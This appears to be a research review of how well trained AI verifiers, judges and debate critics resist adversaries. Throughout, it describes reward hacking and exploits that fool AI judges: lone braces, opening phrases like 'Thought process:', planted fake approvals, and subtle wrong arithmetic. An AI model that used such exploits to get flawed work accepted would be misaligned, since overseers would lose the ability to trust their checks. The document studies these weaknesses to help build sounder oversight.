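A verifier with a serious exploit could have passed all three attacks, because the criteria for a successful attack were demanding. Suppose the verifier gives top scores to wrong solutions of any problem about people's ages, and these make up a tenth of the problems, but it catches every other mistake. A score-only attacker that learned this would get the age problems wrong and might get the rest right. Its accuracy would then be around 90%, far above the 20% that counts as a success. The other two attackers would give wrong solutions to almost every problem, but nine in ten of those would score badly and pull the average score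 down. The experiment would record no exploit within 8,000 steps, although a prover could reliably get wrong answers accepted on a tenth of the problems.

Steps-to-exploit is a rough measure of how much training someone would need to build a prover that is mostly wrong and still convincing. This makes it useful for ranking verifiers, which is mainly what Kirchner and colleagues use it for. But an attacker has to do this training only once. After finding an exploit that works across many problems, the attacker can reuse it just by writing another solution. The attacks on the hundredth-size verifiers stopped at 8,000 steps without succeeding, so it is unknown how many more steps an exploit would have taken, or whether more training would ever have produced one.

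The attackers had limited time and also a limited range of attacks. They used the same model as the training prover, and a small penalty discouraged them from departing from how that model normally writes. Such an attacker is likely to produce otherwise ordinary solutions with subtle errors, which Kirchner and colleagues wanted the verifier to catch, but it is unlikely to submit a lone opening brace.

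These results also have a selection problem, though a milder one than in the toy tasks. The verifier's training data mixes solutions from all earlier rounds, and Kirchner and colleagues chose the proportions by checking whether robustness during training rose from round to round. They did this only for the thousandth-size verifier and reused the proportions for other sizes. The improvement at that size is partly due to this tuning, so the results for the hundredth-size verifiers are better evidence.

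### When the verifier did not improve

Training worked only when the verifier's size was in a middle range. It followed much the same course for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

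When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. One answer to the problem about Shawna's father opens with many sentences promising to define useful concepts, calculates that 3 times 5 is 190, and concludes that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". This failure matters because, in the intended use, provers may be far more capable than their verifiers. The experiments give no reason to expect a method that works at a thousandfold gap to keep working as the gap grows.

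The prover's reward also mattered. In a separate series of runs, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover on the verifier's score alone, with no helpful or sneaky role. After several rounds, this kind of prover could no longer exploit some of the verifiers within 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues then attacked two sizes of verifier from these runs using the other two rewards. Resistance to those attacks sometimes rose over the rounds and sometimes didn't. Only the attacker's reward had changed, while the base model and the problems stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence in the study that a verifier can become robust to its training adversary without becoming robust in general.

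During training with the gated reward, steps-to-exploit fell between rounds 1 and 3 and did not start rising until round 5, possibly because the two roles had developed styles that were easy to tell apart.

A second measure of robustness did rise in both series. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues mixed equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and checked whether the verifier scored a correct one highest. The wrong solutions were the prover's ordinary output, not a new attacker's attempts to fool the verifier. The researchers also left out problems that the prover nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, because they could not collect enough solutions of both kinds.

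The exploits that survived became harder for people to see. A sneaky solution from round 3 works out how many gallons of paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so buys four gallons instead of three. The rest of the solution is correct. In a pilot study, ten people who had one minute per solution were less accurate at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues say the pilot may be flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month and may have learned or tired. If the effect is real, making a verifier harder to fool does not by itself protect people from the wrong solutions it still accepts.

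### An adversary that knows the answer

Kim and Lee ran a variant of this game with much smaller models. One model, the solver, learns only to get answers right. A second, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a verifier can check it. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the true answer and has to argue for a different one. This strengthens the adversary because it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. The translator has 7 billion parameters and the verifier 1.5 billion.

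Separating the two jobs preserved accuracy. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. The evidence that the verifier became robust is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in round 2 than in round 1, and Kim and Lee infer from this that the verifier had improved. They ran eight rounds but show how training progressed only for the first two, and they report no separate attack on the finished verifier.

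Kim and Lee's sample solutions give another reason to doubt that better arguments explain the verifier's success. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The honest translator's solution from round 8 gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Since the working is the same in both, a verifier that tells them apart must either do the last addition itself or rely on something other than the argument. Kim and Lee do not give the verifier's scores for these two solutions.

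Kim and Lee also partly reproduced the original game, with different models, a different loss and a sneaky prover that again knew the answer. In round 4, the sneaky prover went eight passes through the data without matching the helpful prover's scores, and they stopped there. OpenAI treats the same outcome as the end of training. But the prover from this run solved only 22.3% of the test problems, so the adversary may have failed because the training had produced a weak model rather than because the verifier was strong.

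### Arguing about code

Hammond and Adam-Day compared several forms of the prover-verifier game, including some that let the verifier question the prover over several rounds. In a small experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten nodes had the same structure. A verifier that could ask questions learned to do this almost perfectly. Verifiers in the single-message and two-prover forms did not improve, mainly because this problem has a simple checking method that requires questions and is harder to learn with more than one prover.

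Their larger experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. To make wrong programs, they had GPT-4o-mini insert subtle bugs into working ones, typically by changing about seven characters. In each of eight rounds, they sampled dialogues and fine-tuned both models on them. The question-and-answer games, with one prover or two, improved accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

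They also measured worst-case performance by running the trained models ten times on each test program and counting the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most forms of the game did much better on this measure than the verifier alone. This is the worst case over programs with the prover fixed, whereas the soundness condition is about the worst prover. The measure is also lenient. If the prover fools the verifier 80% of the time on some program, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so that program will usually not be counted.

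The prover in this experiment can only argue about bugs already in the programs, whereas a real attacker could write whatever program the verifier is most likely to accept. Hammond and Adam-Day do not report testing the finished verifiers against a new prover in their main results.

### Adversarial training without a soundness test

Several recent projects train a verifier against an adversary to improve a solver, and judge success by the solver's performance. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to turn correct steps of mathematical reasoning into wrong ones that a verifier would accept. The generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that fools the verifier, 0 for a wrong step that the verifier catches, and −1 for a correct step. Half of the verifier's training data consists of correct steps, and the other half comes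 from current and past generators, so that the verifier can still detect the kinds of errors that earlier generators produced.

They then used the verifier to guide other models through benchmark problems, which raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest comparable verifier. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) reports gains of 7.3 and 10.0 points for two models on a mathematics competition. These gains are a good reason to use such training, but they provide little information about how often a verifier accepts wrong answers under attack, because a model that is trying to solve a problem has no reason to look for ways to fool the verifier.

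In Juneja and colleagues' game, a program decides whether the generator's steps are wrong by comparing their wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution. The program might mark a correct but unusual step as wrong, and the generator would then be rewarded for "fooling" a verifier that correctly accepted the step. Any count of successful attacks is affected by errors in deciding which answers are wrong.

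### Adversaries from outside the game

None of the studies of co-trained verifiers includes among its main results an attack from outside the game, such as one by people or a different family of models. Kirchner and colleagues come closest with their separately trained provers. Two other experiments used outside attackers, but on verifiers that had not trained against a prover.

Zhang and colleagues told a language model to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, using two different strategies. One strategy fooled the verifier, an unmodified Claude Haiku 4.5, on 12 questions (6.1%), and the other fooled it on 18 (9.1%). These are false-acceptance rates measured over a known number of attempts, and Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the two strategies they tried.

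Earlier results with the same verifier and questions suggest that the strategies were weak. In *Trust but Verify*, a prover that was trying to be right had its first answer accepted on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were correct. Its accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 points lower. This means that for every 100 questions, the verifier accepted about 12 wrong answers and did not accept about 11 others. It seems to have accepted about half of the prover's honest mistakes but less than a tenth of its deliberate lies, though the comparison is rough because it uses rounded figures from separate runs. One plausible reason for the difference is that an honest mistake comes with the reasoning that misled the prover, which may also mislead the verifier, while a prover told to defend an arbitrary wrong answer has to invent an argument for it. Testing a verifier only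 against provers told to lie can therefore overstate how well it catches ordinary errors.

Searching for exploits can also take far less compute than training a prover. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes an attack that generates 16 slightly different versions of a program, keeps the one the verifier scores highest, and repeats this 250 times. Against a frozen learned verifier, the score stopped rising after about 15 steps, or about 240 candidates. The search then stayed stuck on programs with an average true quality of 0.178, which the verifier consistently overrated. The same search against a sound verifier reached 0.869. The learned verifier was a simple one, so this result does not show that a co-trained language model would be fooled as quickly, but it does show that reinforcement learning steps are not the only way to measure how much effort an attack takes.

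| Study | Adversary | Budget | Result | Widest claim the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | The game's prover, optimised against the frozen verifier, and its messages, optimised directly | 500 training steps, or up to 300 steps on messages | False-acceptance rate of 0 to about 1% for selected verifiers | This training can produce a verifier that resists these two attacks on toy tasks |
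| Kirchner and colleagues | Separate attacking provers with three rewards, from the same base model | Up to 8,000 reinforcement learning steps | Hundredth-size verifiers resisted after round 0, and thousandth-size ones stayed exploitable until round 4 | For some sizes, it takes longer to train a prover of this kind to be mostly wrong and still convincing |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | The game's own provers, arguing about programs with fixed bugs | Eight rounds of fine-tuning, then ten dialogues per program | Accuracy around 11% higher in the best games | Dialogue with these provers helps this verifier judge programs of this kind |
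| Kim and Lee | The game's own sneaky translator, which knows the true answer | Up to eight passes through the data per round | Round 2 took more steps than round 1 | This translator found the second verifier harder to fool than the first |
| Juneja and colleagues | An error generator in training, but only ordinary solvers in the main test | Up to five samples per step in the test | Solver accuracy 3.4 points higher | The verifier is better at guiding solvers that are not trying to fool it |
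| Zhang and colleagues | A model told to defend wrong answers | Two strategies on 198 questions | False-acceptance rates of 6.1% and 9.1% | These two strategies rarely fool this verifier on these questions |
| *Proof-Carrying Cognition* | Search by small changes to programs | 250 steps of 16 changes on 40 tasks | Score stopped rising after about 15 steps while true quality stayed low | This simple learned verifier has exploits that are cheap to find |

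## What debate experiments have measured

In a debate, the critic is part of the safeguard, so a failed attack is harder to interpret than in a prover-verifier game. Suppose that after debate training, the defender, the debater who proposes the solution, no longer wins by claiming Shawna's father is 36. The judge may have redone the multiplication, or the critic may have pointed out that 5 times 9 is 45. But the judge might still accept some other wrong solution that this critic cannot refute and this defender has never tried. The debate would then look stable only because the two debaters' weaknesses happen to match, and a new defender could win with wrong answers against the same judge and critic.

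The critic can also fool the judge. For example, it might persuade the judge to reject the correct answer, 45, by objecting that the problem does not say whether the father is a stepfather. This is a failure of completeness, not soundness. A single measure of the judge's quality may not show which debater is fooling it.

### A stronger solver and a frozen judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early experiment, trained debaters against each other and found that the judge became more accurate. The debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and the rules assigned them the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues instead let the defender write its own solution and asked whether a critic reduces reward hacking.

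Kenton and colleagues used versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash as debaters and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems. The debaters started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Both debaters reasoned in private before writing, and the critic's visible reply was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with the judge but no critic, and with the answer key in place of the judge.

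They measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth scores 0. Kenton and colleagues count a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking. The measure picks up hacking by either debater but does not separate the two, as these two imaginary judges show:

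| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | False-acceptance rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 40% | 0.65 |
| Judge B | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0.65 |

A steady MCC is therefore compatible with a changing false-acceptance rate, which Kenton and colleagues do not report separately.

Without a critic, the defender's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked and then declined. The defender learned to insert comments into its solutions, written as if the judge or a critic were approving the solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

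In one late example, nine letters arrive in order on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solution gives 128, based on the assumption that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch and is typed first. But letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive at any later point, so the correct count is 704. The solution also includes a claim that the critic can find no flaws, although this run had no critic. The judge repeated the steps and accepted the answer.

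With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Holds |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The figures also pool three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different settings, and the answer-key result comes from a single run.

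The two-point difference in peak accuracy probably understates the practical benefit of debate. Developers who train against the judge alone can reach 72.6% only if they know when to stop, which requires an answer key. With debate, they could keep training and lose little accuracy.

These results measure the defender, the only part developers would deploy. In their announcement, Kenton and colleagues say they keep the defender's first solution and discard the rest of the debate. A more accurate defender is a good reason to train with debate. But the defender can become more accurate even if the judge can still be exploited, as long as solving the problem remains an easier way to win than finding an exploit.

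### What the stability tests can detect

One of Kenton and colleagues' further tests helps to show why the judge's MCC held up. They weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Its MCC then fell much faster in debates with a single critique. Letting the defender reply to the critique brought accuracy close to that of the standard judge with one critique. The critic in these runs often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the defender had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The stability in the main experiment therefore depends partly on the judge's ability to work through the mathematics, and it may not carry over to problems that the judge cannot work through.

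Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the debaters were still learning. A win rate can stay steady while both debaters improve at the same speed or cycle through the same strategies, so they used cross-play, which matches a debater from one point in training against opponents from other points. Here the opponents came from 5% of the training run earlier and later. For roughly the first 40% of training, later defenders beat the same critic more often. For roughly the first 25%, later critics beat the same defender more often. After that, neither pattern was consistent, and they saw no clear cycles.

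This is good evidence that learning had stalled, but effective tricks could still have remained. Matches between opponents 5% apart would never reveal a trick that fell out of use but would have worked again half a training run later. All the opponents also came from the same training process, in which one network plays both roles, so a blind spot in that network could affect every match.

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the defender to deceive by writing a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Accuracy started low, but training brought it back to about the usual peak, and by then the defender was ignoring the prompt and solving the problems. They call this a relatively mild stress test and leave learned deception to future work.

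The test is mild because the prompt changed while the reward stayed the same. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their sneaky provers only for wrong solutions, so training kept pushing them to find exploits. The deceptive defender earned the same reward for correct and wrong solutions that received the same votes. Being correct was usually easier, and by the end of training the defender no longer tried to fool the judge.

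By contrast, a deceptive critic paired with the weakened judge invented arithmetic errors throughout training, because its reward for rejections did not discourage this. The judge became less accurate, but the defender improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

Kenton and colleagues report no attack on the finished system by a fresh adversary, in which the judge and the final critic are frozen and a new defender is trained to win with wrong answers. Their experiments with less data suggest that such an attacker might do well. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, skill at mathematics carried over to new problems much less well, while skill at convincing the judge lost less. They suggest that the judge's errors may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an attacker that found an exploit on a few problems could use it on many others.

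### When the critic fools the judge

The results above depend on the critic's word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic's replies grew long, the judge favoured long replies, and the critic won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that the defender's accuracy then collapsed. They expect debaters to learn to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

The word limit did not make the critic honest. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did later. Sometimes it pointed out a step the defender had skipped. At other times it quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real. It also used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, much as a lawyer argues a case regardless of guilt, because they only want the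 defender's first solution to be good. But they regard these surface tricks as judge hacking. They also worry that the word limit could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a frozen defender. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely. The judge can therefore accept a wrong solution even when the critic could have recognised the error.

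In a similar experiment that another team ran at about the same time, the defender's accuracy rose while the critic hacked the judge. The debaters were 30-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the weaker of the two judges was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In longer debates, it agreed with the defender and then attacked the solution in the final turn, when the defender could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The defender still improved, perhaps because its better solutions lost slightly less often.

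Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the other team's easier problems, most of which the debaters could already solve before training and most of whose solutions the judge could already assess. They think this is why the team capped the debaters' reasoning at 768 tokens, a few hundred words. Easy problems may explain why there was less to gain from debate, but they do not explain the hacking very well, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic hacked the judge on harder problems when it had no word limit.

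The other team blames the game's rules, which reward the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. Kenton and colleagues' debates with a single critique had the same two rules, so these rules do not always make the judge unreliable. The tighter word limit is the most likely reason for the different outcomes, but this is a guess, because the models and the number of turns also differed and neither team varied these factors one at a time.

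### Does the critic need training?

If a stable debate results from training the two sides against each other, training the critic should matter. The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for this effect without training any models. For each question, it drew 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then judged every combination. The group could then simulate debaters more strongly optimized to win by using best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n random draws.

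From a pool of N solutions, best-of-n picks the one ranked r from the bottom with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With N = 50 and n = 10, the solution the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of selection, compared with 2% for a random draw. The ranking is reversed for the critic, so larger values of n favour the most damaging critiques. The simulated defender then favours solutions that survive those critiques.

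On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy. Replacing an ordinary critique with the best of ten made no measurable difference on programming questions, formal proofs or visual puzzles, though with only 28 questions the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small benefit. Arcadia Alignment also notes that this kind of selection, unlike training, cannot apply a trick learned on one question to the next.

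That limitation may explain why Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train with the defender. A defender that faces the same critic throughout training can learn what the critic misses. Wu and colleagues (2026) also found in *RLAC* that, when models learn to write factual text and code, critics work better if they keep training than if they stay fixed.

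This finding should worry anyone who wants to rely on debate after training has finished, because the critic no longer adapts then either. The comparison is only suggestive, since the frozen critics Kenton and colleagues used were not the ones their training had produced. But if defenders can learn to get past a fixed critic, a trained critic may protect the judge only while it is still training.

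*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge before any training. It compared debate, in which the critic could agree or disagree with the defender's answer, with consultancy, in which the defender argues for its answer and nobody responds. The experiments used five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's verdicts and cut the false-acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It had no clear effect in the other two.

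In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking after the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. After adding mathematics problems, they wrote in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

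In every pair, the debater and the judge came from the same family of models. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that this might help the judge understand the critic better, but might also lead both to miss the same errors. The authors thought the second effect more likely. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. An error that the defender, the critic and the judge all overlook would never show up as a lost debate.

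*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) is the only one of these experiments to train a protocol designed to resist obfuscated arguments, and the training made little progress. It tested prover-estimator debate, in which the critic assigns a probability to each sub-claim, on questions about long passages, using small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters). The critic's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the defender's reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

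Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a result of using small models. The main defender's behaviour barely changed during training, so it never became the capable opponent that the theory assumes. They also kept the debates shallow and did not test obfuscation. The experiment shows that this protocol is hard to train at a small scale, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the protocol is sound.

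### A judge without a critic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a judge that had neither a critic nor a reference answer. One model both wrote and judged answers to school mathematics problems, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou told it to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while only 20% were correct.

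Zhou derives a limit on how far the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the false-acceptance rate and r the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − ar ≤ 1 − a

The bound holds for any judge, with or without a critic, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. It shows where a large gap is possible, but a small gap is no evidence of soundness. Zhou's results include an example:

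| How the model answered | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap | False-acceptance rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning first | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| With reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |

The second row covers a different, harder set of problems. The gap there looks modest, although the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the defender's accuracy with a critic peaked at about 75%. At that accuracy, the gap cannot exceed about 25 points, however bad the judge is.

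The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them and a Gemma judge 92%. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to accept an answer, 55% still passed. When Zhou trained the model against all three, they jointly accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%.

Changing the order of the judge's work helped far more. Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. Its false-acceptance rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. A judge that solves the problem independently and accepts only a matching answer will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems.

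This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem, and Zhou's could solve 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, answering first made the smallest judge worse. The remedy therefore offers little for the problems debate is meant for, which the judge cannot solve alone. Zhou describes debate as a separate mechanism and did not test it, so the results are better evidence about what a judge faces when its critic is useless than about debate.

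Zhou's repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model also shows that a single training run can mislead. Under the same settings, the trained model learned to fool the judge in three of five runs. If an experimenter had done only one of the other two, the judge would have appeared to resist training.

### People as judges

The original proposal for debate uses a human judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric sways human judges when the evidence stays the same. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known bias: longer arguments, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or early information that frames what follows. Each of 369 participants read one debate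 and chose a suspect.

The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for the individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants could identify which side was using a tactic, and those who did were less likely to choose that side.

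Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so the average does not describe the effect of rhetoric in general. The study is closer to an attack that was selected by testing it on AI judges and then also worked on people. The attack worked for whichever side used it, so it can help a wrong answer win or help a critic defeat a correct one.

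Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But that side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people judged claims more accurately after reading a debate. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose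 from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser argued for one assigned statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not significant.

The rise in accuracy after debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, and people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. The false side still won 42% of the debates. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

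AI judges had mixed results in the same study. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The debaters were the same for both judges, so a result for one judge may not hold for another.

The two studies of people are compatible, since a debate can correct some false beliefs and still reward rhetoric. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, and Carro and colleagues used debaters with no debate training. Neither study shows how often people would accept wrong answers from a debater trained on human verdicts.

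## Why a trained adversary can miss an exploit that exists

Several things can make an adversary miss an exploit, such as the odd phrase that fools the small verifier. An auditor can find signs of most of these causes in the training records or with a few quick tests.

### The adversary never writes the exploit

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an answer only if the policy (the model being trained) writes it and the verifier rewards it. Lyu and colleagues calculate an exploit's exposure by multiplying the share of the policy's answers that use the exploit by the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Their policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so an exploit that appeared in 2% of its answers and that the judge accepted 60% of the time would earn about three rewards per step.

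Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts which exploit a policy finds first, using 14 patterns known to fool judges. These included a lone opening brace, random characters and bare claims that the answer is correct. The seven judges were language models that compared each answer with a reference. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote any of the patterns unprompted (19 times in 174,760 answers), so they planted the patterns in its fine-tuning examples. They planted each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and rotated the doses so that a pattern common in one starting policy was rare in another. They recorded every exposure before training, then did 36 runs of 300 steps with the judge's verdict as the only reward.

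A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six runs, and the one that the policy wrote most often in only two. In six further runs, they planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the two rates. Exposure was right every time. Two of those runs went as follows:

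| Run | Planted pattern | Share of answers | Judge accepts | Expected rewards per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Took hold |
| A | Claims that certain theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never took hold |
| B | Claims that certain theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Took hold |
| B | Imitates a system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never took hold |

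In run A, the judge accepted the claim about theorems nine times out of ten, but the policy stopped writing it once the other pattern took over. Someone who learned about this judge only from that run would have missed its worse flaw.

One judge accepted a lone brace as the answer on 63% of problems, yet a policy trained against it for 76,800 samples, without planted patterns, never exploited it. Only five of the policy's answers fit any of the 14 patterns. The policy was trained to score well, which it could do by solving the problems. A sneaky prover earns nothing for correct answers, so training would push it harder towards other kinds of answer, and it might have found the brace.

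Any adversary that learns from its own samples has trouble learning rare exploits. Suppose the policy writes an exploit once in a million samples and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In a run of 76,800 samples, the exploit would earn an average of 76,800 × 0.000001 × 0.9, or about 0.07 rewards. In the 12 runs with exploitation, patterns earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold. At a constant rate, 234 rewards would require about 260 million samples, or about 3,400 runs. Patterns do become more common as the policy earns rewards for them, but in these experiments the winning patterns earned rewards at no more than 3.4 times their starting rate. Even at 3.4 times the starting rate, 234 rewards would require about 1,000 runs.

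A verifier can take longer to exploit after each round of training, a common sign of progress, and still have most of its exploits. Patterns with half the exposure took about twice as long to take hold. A verifier might have a hundred unrelated exploits, each with half the exposure of the one before, and each round of training might find and remove only the most exposed one. If an exploit takes hold after 300 rewards and the first earns four per step, the adversary needs 75 steps in the first round, then 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 in the next four. The verifier then seems much more robust, but 95 exploits remain. A real verifier may learn something more general from each attack, but a rising number of steps doesn't show that it has. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two of their runs, another pattern took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

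An auditor can check for this cause by counting how often a string that the verifier accepts appears in the adversary's samples. If it never appears, the adversary never tested it. A small sample can't establish that the policy doesn't write the string, because a pattern missing from 4,000 answers could still occur in almost one in 1,300.

### Trying strings by hand

Testing a judge on fixed strings requires no training and can find exploits that a policy rarely writes. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten strings on five sets of questions. The strings were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six phrases such as "Solution" and "Thought process:". None of them answers a question, and the judges were given the reference answers.

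| Judge | Average false-acceptance rate | Worst string and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of this weakness. Qwen2.5 72B agreed with human graders on those answers about as well as the best judges did. A flaw could also be limited to particular wording or a particular kind of question. On competition mathematics, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of a set of high-school mathematics problems but on none of the general-knowledge questions. An adversary could easily miss a serious exploit by trying a similar phrase that doesn't work,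 or by training on the wrong kind of question.

A policy had found the first of these flaws during training. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly phrases that normally open a solution, and the judge kept rewarding them. Policies often write such phrases, which probably explains why this one found them. Zhao and colleagues found only later that a colon can also work.

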